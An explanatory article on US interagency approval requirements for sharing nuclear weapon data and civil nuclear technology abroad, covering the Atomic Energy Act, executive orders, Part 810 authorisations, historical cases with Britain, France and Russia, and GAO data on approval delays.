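# Interagency approval before sensitive technology or technical data is released abroad

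## What is an interagency approval requirement, and how does it differ from an export licence?

An interagency approval requirement is a legal rule that bars sensitive information from going abroad until an agency other than the one proposing the transfer has formally agreed to it or made a stated finding about the risk. For example, the US Department of Defense might want to give an ally data on nuclear weapons so that the two countries can plan a common defence. This is Restricted Data, the US legal category for information on nuclear weapons and nuclear material, which is secret from its creation unless the government declassifies it. The Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, prohibits agencies from exchanging Restricted Data with another nation except by a few routes. The Defense Department's route requires a formal finding that the transfer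 will promote the common defence and security and "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to it.

Congress assigned that finding to the President, who has delegated most of the work. Under the National Archives' *Executive Order 10841* (1959), as amended, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy make the finding together, so Defense cannot release the data on its own judgement. The agreement under which the data are shared requires a similar finding. When the United States and Britain proposed to amend their 1958 agreement on atomic energy for defence, the two Secretaries sent President Biden a joint memorandum recommending the change, and he made the finding himself in the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2024).

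### Terms shared with export control

Approval requirements share many terms with export control law, which governs what may leave a country. Technical data means the information needed to design, make or use a controlled item, whether written, spoken or electronic. The State Department's definition, which applies to weapons, appears under *Technical data* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It covers blueprints, photographs, plans and instructions, but not basic marketing descriptions or the general science taught in schools and universities. The Commerce Department has separate rules for dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses (advanced chips, for instance). Those rules use "technology" to mean much the same thing.

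The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that licenses dual-use exports, defines the acts Commerce controls in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology, or receives the technology in a spoken or written exchange. A factory tour or a conversation can be enough. A release to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. It does not cover permanent residents of the United States.

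Commerce and State define "that person's country" differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that Commerce looks only at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while State looks at every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who was once an Iranian citizen and is now a Canadian one would be Canadian under Commerce's rules, and both Canadian and Iranian under State's.

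Most export rules do not cover published information. BIS treats technology as published once anyone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them, but they become subject to the rules if a researcher or company decides to keep them proprietary. The rules still cover some published encryption software and computer files ready for use in a machine that makes guns, but these exceptions are narrow. By contrast, information stays in the Restricted Data category until the Energy Department determines that publishing it would pose no "undue risk".

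### Five degrees of involvement

A second agency can have anything from a courtesy copy to a veto. The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, placed the arrangements found in American law on a spectrum, according to how heavy a burden each puts on the agency that wants to act. For transfers of sensitive information and material, five arrangements matter most, and US nuclear law has an example of each:

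- Notice: the proposing party must announce the transfer before making it. The Secretary of Energy must report to committees of Congress at least 14 days before authorising the transfer of certain civil nuclear technologies to certain countries.
- Consultation: the proposing party must ask the reviewing agency, whose objection does not stop the transfer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent regulator of civil nuclear power, must consult the Secretary of Defense about physical protection before it licenses some exports of nuclear material.
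- Concurrence: the reviewing agency must agree, so its refusal stops the transfer unless a higher authority overrides it. The Secretary of Energy needs the State Department's concurrence before authorising an American company to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad.
- Certification: an official must sign a statement that a set condition is met. Energy Department staff may show Restricted Data to a member of the armed forces only if the head of the relevant Defense agency has certified that the person's duties require it.
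- Joint determination: two agencies must make the finding together. Energy and Defense decide jointly whether data on the military use of atomic weapons can be published without unreasonable risk.

These labels are a rough guide to strength and no more. Certification in particular depends on who signs. In the example above, which concerns access inside the United States, the signature comes from the department whose own people want the data, so it protects the Energy Department less than an outsider's signature would. (Defense must also determine that the access will not endanger security, which again is its own judgement about its own staff.)

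A requirement to consult another agency can work as a veto. Freeman and Rossi give the example of the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult the wildlife agencies before major actions. An agency is formally free to reject the advice, but doing so risks penalties and defeat in court. Freeman and Rossi also describe arrangements between consultation and concurrence. When the federal hydropower regulator licenses a dam, for example, it must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it publishes findings that doing so would conflict with the law, so it has to justify any departure from them.

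Legislators often combine several degrees of interagency involvement in one rule. The U.S. Code provision on helping to produce nuclear material abroad requires the State Department's agreement but only consultation with the NRC and the Departments of Commerce and Defense. Under a 2015 addition, the Energy Department's 14-day notice to Congress must state whether any of the consulted agencies objected or asked for conditions. This gives those agencies some leverage, although the Secretary of Energy can still approve a transfer over their objections.

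### Five features of any approval rule

Any approval requirement can be described by who proposes the transfer, who reviews it, the risk standard, the silence rule (what happens if the reviewer does not answer in time) and who settles a disagreement. Executive Order 10841 covers all five in a few paragraphs. When Defense proposes a transfer, Energy reviews it, and either agency can block it because the finding is joint.

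The risk standard is the test officials must apply, and small differences in its wording change what they must show. To share weapon data, they must find that the transfer will promote security and that its risk is not unreasonable. They may therefore accept some risk in return for a military benefit, but a harmless transfer with no benefit would fail. The standard for nuclear production work abroad is that the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States", which requires no positive benefit. The test for giving a service member Restricted Data is that access will not endanger the common defence and security. On its face, that wording leaves less room for a trade-off, though it is unclear how differently officials read these phrases in practice.

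Depending on whose approval is required, a failure to act can either allow a release or block it. Once the two Secretaries have made their joint finding on data for an ally's defence planning, they refer it to the President, and it takes effect after 15 days unless he disapproves. If either Secretary does not act, however, there is no joint finding and the data cannot be transferred. Congress has a role similar to the President's for civil nuclear cooperation agreements. The Energy Secretary signed one with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, and Congress then had 90 days to consider it, according to NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The agreement takes effect unless both chambers pass resolutions of opposition in that time, as Reuters' *US Removing Guardrails From Proposed Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explained while the deal was still a draft.

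NRC export licences have the opposite default. Under the U.S. Code, the Commission may not issue a licence for nuclear material or a reactor until the Secretary of State has notified it that the executive branch judges the export "not inimical" to the common defence and security. The executive branch has 60 days to decide, and the Secretary can extend that. If the decision is late, the export stays blocked, which protects security but makes the exporter wait.

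Under the order, disagreements go to the President, with the recommendations of each Secretary and any other agency concerned. Other rules are vaguer. When Congress rewrote the provision on foreign nuclear production in 1978, it told the agencies to agree on deadlines for collecting views, on named officials responsible for meeting them and on procedures for appeals to higher authorities. It left the content of those procedures to the agencies. The list suggests that lawmakers expected delays and disputes.

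### How licensing differs, and where the two overlap

An export licence is a government's permission for an exporter to make a transfer that the rules would otherwise forbid. In ordinary commercial cases, a private company applies for the licence, and the question is usually whether a particular listed item may go to a particular customer. Trade is allowed by default. BIS states that an item can fall under its regulations without needing a licence, because one is needed only where another part of the rules requires it, for instance because of the item, its destination or its intended use.

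Interagency approval requirements tend to differ from export licences in two ways. They often start from a ban, as with Restricted Data, so nothing can be released abroad without a positive finding. They also often bind the government itself, even when no exporter has applied for anything. The Energy Department, for example, must obtain the concurrence of the Secretary of State, and consult the NRC and the Secretary of Defense, before it enters into what the U.S. Code calls a "subsequent arrangement", a follow-on deal under an existing nuclear cooperation agreement (approving a partner's transfer of nuclear fuel to a third country, say). Commercial licensing rules, by contrast, can exclude the government's own transfers. When the Defense Department sells equipment to a foreign government under its arms sales programme, the sale falls outside the Commerce regulations, even if they would have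 covered a private company selling the same item.

Interagency approval requirements and export licences overlap. The ban on helping with nuclear production abroad applies to "any person", including private companies, and a company that wants to do such work applies to the Energy Department much as an exporter applies for a licence. Many export licences also need a second agency's agreement. The NRC licence is the clearest example, since the Commission cannot act without the executive branch's judgement. This requirement also covers material that the Energy Department itself distributes. Other departments help review Commerce licences too, under a procedure with its own deadlines and appeals.

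Even a simple export licence is an approval requirement in the broad sense, because someone other than the exporter has to agree to the transfer. An interagency approval requirement adds a second official judgement, from a body with a different mission. If one agency's approval is enough for the transfer to go ahead, the rule is only a licence requirement, whatever its title.

### Why legislators split the decision

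The usual argument for requiring a second agency's approval is that the agency proposing a transfer gains from it and is badly placed to weigh the harm. A defence ministry that shares secrets gets a better-prepared ally, and an energy ministry that shares reactor technology gets contracts for its industry. The US Energy Department, for example, said that the Saudi agreement would be worth billions of dollars. Other agencies often have the expertise to judge what a recipient could do with the information or what its government intends.

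Freeman and Rossi treat expertise as one of several reasons Congress divides authority among agencies. Division also makes regulatory capture harder, because an interest group has to win over two agencies instead of one, and it helps Congress learn of problems with little effort, because a dissenting agency has reason to complain. Other reasons are less principled. Committees want a role for the agencies they oversee, and lawmakers who could not accept giving the whole decision to either agency may settle for giving it to both. Some overlaps are accidents left by laws passed decades apart. Freeman and Rossi's examples come largely from environmental and energy regulation, so they support the general point better than any claim about exports, but the same motives could readily apply there. A legislator who wants to strengthen allies and one who fears the spread of weapons could both vote for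 a rule under which Defense and Energy must agree.

Splitting a decision between two agencies weakens accountability, because each can blame the other. A reluctant agency with a veto can also stall transfers that most of the government wants. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, raises a constitutional concern that laws forcing agencies to coordinate may blur the lines of responsibility within the executive branch and shield the agencies from the President, unless presidents supervise the process. The rule on nuclear weapon data guards well against this, because the President can disapprove a finding on defence planning data within the 15 days and decides whenever the two Secretaries cannot agree. The concern is stronger where the appeal route rests on an agreement among the agencies.

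## How does the United States decide whether nuclear weapon data may go to another country?

The joint finding by the Secretaries of Defense and Energy is one step in a process that starts from a ban. Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars the United States from exchanging Restricted Data with any other nation until an international arrangement has set up "effective and enforceable" safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. The idea goes back to a November 1945 declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada. Governments have never agreed on such an arrangement, so every transfer has to fit one of the exceptions in section 144.

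### Three routes for weapon data

Section 144(a) covers civil data, such as data on reactors, and excludes weapon design. The section's next three paragraphs set out how weapon data may be shared. They still refer to the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in 1974. The Energy Department now performs the commission's role.

| Paragraph | Who leads | What may go | Who may receive it |
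|---|---|---|---|
| 144(b), from 1954 | Defense, with Energy's help | Restricted Data needed for defence plans, training, judging enemies' capabilities and building compatible delivery systems | Allies, and regional defence organisations such as NATO |
| 144(c), from 1958 | Energy, with Defense's help | Data on weapons themselves and on military reactors | Allies; for weapon data, only those that have already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons |
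| 144(d), from 1994 | Energy, with Defense's help, for Restricted Data | Data needed to account for nuclear material and weapons, verify a treaty or set classification standards | Any nation that has signed the necessary agreement |

Under the Act, the President decides, and in each case one agency leads and the other assists. The Act does not require the second agency to concur. Its veto comes from Executive Order 10841, which requires the two agencies to make the finding jointly under paragraphs (b) and (c). A President could rewrite that order without Congress's approval.

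The first two routes are open only while the recipient is making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. Congress left that condition out of the 1994 paragraph, so a rival can qualify. But the finding must also cover the other country, so sharing must promote the security interests of both nations and pose no unreasonable risk to either. The National Archives text of the order does not mention paragraph (d), which suggests that the President must make that finding personally.

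### What "unreasonable risk" asks of officials

On every route, sharing the data must benefit security and must not pose an "unreasonable risk" to it, but the Act does not define "unreasonable". When the President approves an agreement, he must put his determination in writing but does not have to give reasons, so outsiders have little to check a decision against.

The stricter "will not endanger" test for service members also applies to the Energy Department's own employees. Before an employee sees Restricted Data, investigators must report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Section 145 of the U.S. Code chapter also requires the department to set written standards for those investigations. Congress required nothing similar for foreign transfers. The difference makes some sense, because the department can hire someone else if a job applicant looks risky, but it cannot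 easily replace an ally such as Britain.

### The formal agreement and Congress's part

Each of these routes requires a formal agreement for cooperation. Under section 123 of the Act, the agreement must state its terms, duration and scope. The recipient must guarantee that it will not pass Restricted Data to unauthorised people, or beyond its own jurisdiction, without American consent.

The Secretary of Energy sends the President a draft agreement for sharing nuclear weapon data. For most kinds of military agreement, the Secretary of Defense sends it instead if the Defense Department will carry it out. The President then approves the agreement and makes the risk finding. Civil nuclear agreements take a longer path through several agencies, including the State Department, which must write an assessment of the proliferation risk.

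Congress has 60 days of continuous session to consider a weapon data agreement, which goes to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both chambers. As with civil agreements, it can take effect unless a joint resolution against it becomes law. Before 1985 the two chambers could block an agreement by a concurrent resolution, which a President cannot veto. Opponents now need the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, so Congress has little chance of stopping an agreement he wants. Civil agreements also require 30 days of consultation with the committees beforehand. On paper, an agreement to sell reactors therefore gets more scrutiny than one to share weapon data, though weapon data agreements are usually with close allies. Once an agreement is in force, the Act does not require Congress to approve each transfer made under it.

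### Publishing weapon data

Limits on foreign transfers would achieve little if one agency could publish the data on its own. The Energy Department can declassify most Restricted Data alone, but under section 142(c), it and the Defense Department must jointly decide whether to publish data that they agree relate primarily to the military use of atomic weapons. If they disagree about publication, the President decides. This requirement is harder to change than the one for joint determinations on foreign transfers, because Congress wrote both the shared decision and the President's role in settling disagreements into the statute, which an executive order cannot override.

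Section 142(d) creates a category called Formerly Restricted Data. The name is misleading, because the information is still secret. If the Departments of Energy and Defense agree that ordinary defence secrecy can protect some data on the military use of nuclear weapons, Energy must move those data out of the Restricted Data category. The U.S. armed forces can then work with them under their normal secrecy rules, but the data may go abroad only under an agreement arranged through section 144(b) or (d). The U.S. Code has no provision for the President to settle disagreements over these decisions, so if the departments disagree, the data stay in the Restricted Data category. Since 2013 the departments have also been able to decide jointly to return weapon design information to that category.

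### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a US Air Force office wants to give an ally the data its aircraft need to carry American nuclear bombs. The working procedure appears in the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Foreign Governments and Regional Defense Organizations* (2011), an instruction that the department last revised in 2020. Read together with the Act and Executive Order 10841, it gives this sequence:

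1. The two governments must have an agreement for cooperation in force.
2. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy consult other agencies and make their joint finding for the proposed cooperation. The 15-day referral to the President follows.
3. The Air Force office, known as the sponsor, establishes that the ally needs the data. It checks that any other office whose information is in the package has authorised its release, and sends the proposal to the Joint Atomic Information Exchange Group (JAIEG), which acts for both departments.
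4. JAIEG checks that the data fall within the finding and the approved programme of cooperation, and that no policy constraint rules them out.
5. JAIEG's chief approves the proposal or refuses all or part of it. If the chief cannot decide, a senior official from each department settles the question together. The sponsor may appeal a refusal, and both departments then consider it.
6. The sponsor releases the data or authorises JAIEG to do so. The ally, for its part, certifies that the people receiving the data have authority to do so.

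Officials weigh the risk of a whole programme of cooperation in the second step. JAIEG then mostly checks whether each document fits what the Secretaries have already accepted. This makes routine exchange with a close ally practical, but an overly broad finding could let through many documents that nobody would have approved individually.

*Executive Order 10956* (Kennedy, 1961) later added the 15-day referral for data shared under section 144(b), but not for weapon design data shared under 144(c), for which the two Secretaries' finding is enough. The order does not explain this odd difference. One possible reason is that many allies can qualify under 144(b) and very few under 144(c).

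JAIEG has no deadline under the instruction, so data stays in the United States until the review is finished. American nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, which have worked with Britain for decades, may send it information covered by an existing finding without referring each item to JAIEG, although JAIEG issues guidance and keeps records. The content of a briefing or laboratory visit can't be written out beforehand, so the sponsor submits guidelines on what speakers may cover and supplies a transcript or detailed summary afterward.

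Other parts of the government must also follow these controls. Eisenhower authorised the Central Intelligence Agency to share atomic information in 1960, and Kennedy did the same for the State Department in 1962. Both orders barred any communication outside procedures that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department had approved.

### Britain: twelve years of separation

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and their government expected the partnership to continue after the war. Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted sharing nuclear information with other countries and made no exception for allies. Britain decided in 1947 to build a bomb alone and tested one in October 1952.

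In the early 1950s American officials began to separate data on using atomic weapons from data on making them. In a policy paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954*, officials expected to share some information on tactical and strategic use through military channels. They would withhold information on design and manufacture from every foreign government unless they later found that sharing it was in the national interest. The 1954 Act made a similar distinction, allowing allies to receive data for planning and training but nothing that would reveal important information about the design of a weapon's nuclear components.

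By 1958 Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made American leaders more eager for capable allies. On 2 July Congress removed the restriction on design data from section 144(b) and added section 144(c). Britain and the United States signed their defence agreement the next day. Britain was then the only ally that met the "substantial progress" condition.

The 1946 ban delayed Britain's nuclear weapons program but did not stop it, and an ally spent scarce money and scientists rediscovering what Americans already knew. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to having passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, but he had done most of the damage before the ban existed. His case is better evidence for the security guarantees that the law now requires of recipients than for a complete cut-off.

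The "substantial progress" condition limits the spread of weapons, since the United States may help improve an existing arsenal but may not help start a new one. But an ally gets American help only after it has gone a long way towards the bomb on its own, which is an awkward incentive for the United States to offer when it wants to discourage other countries from trying.

### France and "negative guidance"

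France tested its first bomb in 1960 and had no agreement like Britain's. Kennedy's 1961 agreement with France covered training, military planning, protection against the effects of nuclear weapons and the operation of delivery systems. The United States suspended it in 1966, when President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military structure.

Declassified records in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* show how President Nixon secretly reversed the policy on helping France. French officials asked for help with ballistic missiles in December 1969, and Nixon agreed in principle after meeting President Pompidou in February 1970. The agencies then disagreed for a year. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird opposed giving France a navigation system that would make its missiles more accurate, and the head of the arms control agency argued against any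 help. In March 1971 Nixon approved what his aides called "minimal aid": advice on making existing missiles more reliable, some computer exports and talks on nuclear weapons safety.

Congress delayed the safety talks until June 1972, more than a year after Nixon's decision, because Defense and State Department officials first had to win over the chairman of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The American negotiators' instructions barred them from sharing Restricted Data on weapon design or Formerly Restricted Data. The legal barrier worked to that extent, although one document suggests a loophole for some Formerly Restricted Data. Much of the help with missiles fell outside the Atomic Energy Act because information on how a rocket engine works is not Restricted Data.

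In the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for further help, this time guidance on the trigger for a French warhead. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, proposed that French engineers describe what they were doing and Americans tell them whether they were on the right track, without handing over a design. "We can say, 'That's the wrong way,'" Kissinger explained. He thought that this needed no consent from Congress, and Galley agreed.

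Negative guidance, in which American experts answered questions about another country's weapon designs, rested on a narrow reading of what it means to communicate data. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) compares it to twenty questions. One "no" conveys very little, but it may be all that a designer choosing between two triggers needs. If an American expert uses Restricted Data to answer, the answer conveys some of that data, whatever form it takes. On that view, the practice needed the same finding and agreement as the release of a document. The opposing view is that the Atomic Energy Act controls defined information, and an opinion on someone else's design discloses none of it. This reading would greatly weaken the rule, since a patient questioner could work out almost any design.

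It is uncertain how much negative guidance France received. The records show that Galley asked for it and that Kissinger was willing to discuss it, but the White House deliberately moved slowly. Kissinger told colleagues that he wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him little, to steer French policy in Europe. By 1975 his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt was telling French officials that the Atomic Energy Act stood in the way. The available documents do not show when guidance on the trigger began. But according to WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president from 1974 to 1981, mentioned the technique in his 1991 memoirs.

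The Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the U.S. nuclear exchanges with France in *Foreign Policy* magazine in 1989, after interviewing more than 100 former officials. He concluded that the arrangement "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported the government's reply that the exchanges were fully consistent with the Atomic Energy Act and rested on the 1961 agreement, which the two countries had resumed in 1972 and extended in 1985 to safety, security and reliability. Ullman accepted that much of the technology was unclassified and that most exchanges avoided weapon design. His charge is more persuasive for negative guidance than for the programme as a whole.

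The French case shows two weaknesses in the approval process. The first is that the President has the final say, so the process offers little protection against a White House that wants a transfer. Kissinger himself decided what France would learn and when, and State Department officials did not know about Galley's secret visits in 1973. The second is that conversations are hard to monitor. Ullman's sources admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told French colleagues over lunch once they had permission to talk. To address this problem, JAIEG now requires guidelines before a conversation and a record after it, but it relies on the speakers to report what they said.

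### Sharing weapon locks with rivals

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without permission by requiring a code before the weapon will arm. In the French safety talks, American officials could explain the principle of these locks but not the details.

American officials had already made a similar distinction with the Soviet Union. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly in the hope that Soviet leaders would adopt something similar. The Soviet Union was not an ally, so neither section 144(b) nor 144(c) could apply, and American officials could tell it only what they were willing to make public.

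In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States has helped rivals to secure their weapons, with China as one of his cases. He argues that the answer depends on the technology itself as well as on politics. A simple device spreads once people know the idea, but a complex one depends on practical knowledge that specialists pass on by working together. That work requires trust between them and raises the danger of giving away secrets about one's own weapons.

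If Ding is right, a ban on sharing details does little harm while the locks are simple, and more harm as they become more complicated. The experience with China partly fits this. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes cooperation that grew after the political opening of the 1970s and covered nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. Scientists from the two countries could get to know each other through this work without discussing the weapons themselves.

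There are still good reasons for the ban. Details of an American lock could help an enemy defeat it or reveal something about the weapon it is fitted to. A rival that trusts its safeguards might also keep more weapons ready to fire. But an unauthorised launch by a rival could kill millions of Americans, so helping to prevent one could plausibly "promote" American security in the sense the Act requires. Since 1994, section 144(d) has allowed sharing in support of the "control of and accounting for atomic weapons", which might cover locks. To use it for China, an administration would still need a formal agreement and a presidential finding, and the agreement would have to go before Congress for 60 days.

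### Warhead talks with Russia

Congress wrote section 144(d) in response to the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union broke up, American officials wanted to know how many warheads existed, where they were and whether Russia was dismantling them. Russia would expect the same information in return, and much of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act.

In 1992 Congress allowed the President to publish Restricted Data on the American stockpile if the countries of the former Soviet Union agreed to do the same. In October 1994 it repealed that clause and added section 144(d), which instead permits a confidential exchange with one country. That December the United States and Russia signed an agreement on warhead safety and security, *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994). It let their weapons scientists use unclassified information to work together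 on handling and dismantling warheads safely, without the formal agreement that section 144(d) would have required.

In May 1995 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin issued a joint statement, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1995), that called for reciprocal declarations of nuclear material stockpiles and promised agreements "as soon as possible". American negotiators proposed an agreement for cooperation on exchanging secret stockpile data that would have met the Act's requirements, but Russia broke off the talks later that year. In November 1998 experts from both countries at the Federation of American Scientists' *Workshop on Warhead Transparency* were still listing policy questions that governments had to settle before any meaningful system for checking dismantlement could begin.

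American law explains only part of this failure. After 1994 it allowed the two governments to exchange secrets under a formal agreement, but they never completed one. Russia had its own secrecy laws, little money and hard-liners who opposed the whole effort, while the Pentagon was reluctant to open its weapon facilities to inspectors. The requirement for a formal agreement probably added to the delay, because both sides had to settle how to handle each other's secrets before they could exchange any.

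The secrecy rules had a clearer effect on technology. The simplest way to confirm that a container holds a warhead is to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement reveals facts about the design. A Russian inspector who took such a measurement of an American warhead would receive Restricted Data. Scientists therefore developed information barriers, which are sealed electronics that take the full measurement, compare it with agreed thresholds and show the inspector only a green or red light. In August 2000 American laboratories demonstrated a prototype to Russian officials at Los Alamos. It tested a plutonium weapon component in a closed container for six properties, including whether the plutonium was weapon-grade and whether its mass exceeded a set amount.

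The lights give yes-or-no answers, as negative guidance did, but the two governments agree on the questions in advance and the inspector cannot add to them. Galley's engineers would have chosen their own questions and used each answer to frame the next. With an information barrier, the inspector must trust that the sealed box measures correctly, and the host must trust that it does not store secrets, so each side wants to examine equipment that the other would like to keep closed. No US–Russian treaty has adopted this method for counting warheads.

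## Who must agree before a company shares civil nuclear know-how abroad?

Most of the knowledge needed to build and run a nuclear power station is no longer secret, so the rules on Restricted Data do not cover it. American companies sell it abroad as manuals, software, training and advice. They still need permission because some of it could help a country make material for a bomb.

Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act makes it unlawful for anyone to take part, even indirectly, in developing or producing "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) outside the United States without authorisation (U.S. Code, *Unauthorized dealings in special nuclear material*, 2023). The ban covers ordinary nuclear power stations because a reactor that runs on uranium also produces plutonium.

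A company can get authorisation under an agreement between the two governments, but it usually needs a decision by the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary needs the State Department's concurrence, must consult the NRC, Commerce and Defense, and must find that the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States". In 2015, Congress also required the Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, on transfers to China and Russia.

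The Energy Department applies section 57b through Part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 810 covers know-how about reactors, fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment, heavy water and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). It excludes uranium mining, published information, the results of fundamental research and most work on fusion. A company selling a whole power station deals with the Energy Department for the know-how, the NRC for the reactor and its fuel, and Commerce for the turbines and generators.

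### General and specific authorisation

Most transfers need no application because they fall under a general authorisation, in which the Secretary of Energy approves a whole class of activity in advance. The company must report to the Energy Department within 30 days of starting. It must also have the recipient's agreement not to pass the technology on to places the general authorisation does not cover, unless the department approves.

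The main class is non-sensitive help to a list of approved destinations. The Department of Energy (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore, and the Department of Energy (2026) counted 51 destinations after the Secretary added Thailand in April. When choosing destinations, officials consider whether a country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, its nonproliferation record, and how much nuclear trade it does with American companies. In 2024, U.S. Congress' *118th Congress Public Law 67* set a process for reviewing and amending the list.

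A company needs a specific authorisation, which involves a case-by-case review, if the country is not on the list. It also needs one to share the most sensitive work, such as enrichment, reprocessing or making fuel that contains plutonium, with any country. For example, an American company helping Britain with plutonium fuel has to apply, even though Britain receives American nuclear weapon data.

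In fiscal year 2020 the Department of Energy reviewed 568 reports on generally authorised activities and only 60 on specifically authorised ones. The State Department therefore has its main influence over ordinary reactor know-how when the Secretary of Energy adds a country to the list of generally authorised destinations, because the law requires State to agree to that decision too. After that, officials see individual transfers only in reports filed once the work has begun. The Secretary can later withdraw a general authorisation but cannot take back know-how already shared.

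Two of the general authorisations concern safety, but they differ on whether a company may proceed if the department does not reply. In a radiological emergency, a company that notifies the department in writing may go ahead unless the department objects within 48 hours. For routine safety advice to an existing foreign reactor, the company must wait for written approval, for which the regulation allows 45 days.

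### One application, stage by stage

Suppose an American company wants to train reactor operators in a country that is not on the list. The regulation and GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, give this sequence:

1. The company applies to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. It describes the technology, the recipient, the value of the work and any foreign ownership of its own business.
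2. NNSA analyses the application with help from the national laboratories, the department's lawyers and its Office of Nuclear Energy.
3. NNSA sends the case to the State Department for concurrence, and to the NRC, Commerce and Defense for their views.
4. American diplomats ask the foreign government for written assurances that it will use the technology only for peaceful purposes and will not pass it on without American consent. State does not concur until it has them.
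5. NNSA drafts a recommendation. It should reach the Secretary within 30 days of the other agencies' replies, or 60 if they disagree.
6. The Secretary decides. In 2014 the law did not allow anyone else to do so. Congress has since allowed some delegation, but the Secretary delegated no approvals in fiscal years 2019 or 2020.
7. The company reports when it starts and finishes the work, and must keep to any conditions in the authorisation.

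The Code of Federal Regulations' *Grant of specific authorization* lists ten factors for the Secretary to consider. Most concern the recipient, including whether it honours the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts international inspection of its nuclear material. Others can favour the exporter, such as whether the country could get similar technology elsewhere and the effect on American competitiveness. The regulation does not assign weights to the factors, so officials have wide discretion over what counts as "inimical".

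The agencies have less discretion over sensitive technology. For enrichment technology, the recipient government must give written assurances, the plant must not enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and the terms of the deal must not let the recipient copy the technology, so a country could run an enrichment plant without learning how to build another.

No deadline in this process lets a transfer go ahead by default, and agencies that are only consulted can delay one. The department may return an application without a decision if it cannot complete the required consultations. In 2020 the Director of National Intelligence's office fell behind during the pandemic, and NNSA could not finish its recommendations on China and Russia. In August 2010 the Defense Department asked for limits on what some foreign nationals could see in another case. NNSA put that application on hold for ten months while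 Defense reconsidered. Defense eventually dropped the conditions, and the whole process took 824 days.

### Assurances from foreign governments

The State Department's concurrence matters in practice largely because of the assurances the foreign government gives, but its timing depends on when that government provides them. In April 2009, for example, NNSA sent the other agencies an application to export a computer program to a Chinese university for teaching and research. State concurred in January 2011, about two weeks after the Chinese assurance arrived.

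The State Department found a partial remedy with the United Arab Emirates. In 2010 the two governments agreed on standard wording for assurances, so diplomats no longer had to negotiate each one separately. This approach works best for countries that buy often, and the Emirates received 23 of the 89 specific authorisations granted from 2008 to 2013. Standard wording also makes each assurance more routine, so officials on both sides may give less thought to the particular technology.

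### Foreign employees

Part 810 also covers deemed exports to foreign employees in the United States and, like the Commerce rules, exempts permanent residents. Since 2015, a general authorisation has covered most foreign employees at NRC-licensed plants if they have passed the checks for unescorted access and signed a confidentiality agreement.

In other cases the employer must apply if the person comes from a country not on the list. If the work involves the most sensitive technology, the employer must apply for any foreign national. The application gives the person's education, work history and citizenship, and every country where they have lived for more than six months. The employee promises in writing never to use the technology for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose. This promise replaces the foreign government's assurance, which is sensible because a government could hardly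 guarantee what an emigrant does in an American laboratory.

Cases involving foreign employees do not have to wait for a foreign government. In GAO's audit, the other agencies also answered them faster, with a median of under 50 days against more than 120 for other exports. But the Energy Department's final review took longer, with a median of 285 days against about 114 for other cases. One Indian engineer at an American nuclear plant could not do the full job while waiting for an authorisation that took 14 months, and left before it came. GAO's figures predate the 2015 exemption, which would probably have covered many of these employees.

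### How long approval takes

GAO's 2014 audit provides the most detailed evidence on approval times. The auditors measured how long each stage took for all 89 specific authorisations that the Secretary granted from 2008 to 2013.

| Stage | Target | Median | Longest | Took more than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy's initial review | 30 days | 71 days | 1,035 days | 80 of 89 |
| Review by other agencies | 30 days | 105 days | 810 days | 85 of 89 |
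| Energy's final review | None | 125 days | 921 days | 86 of 89 |

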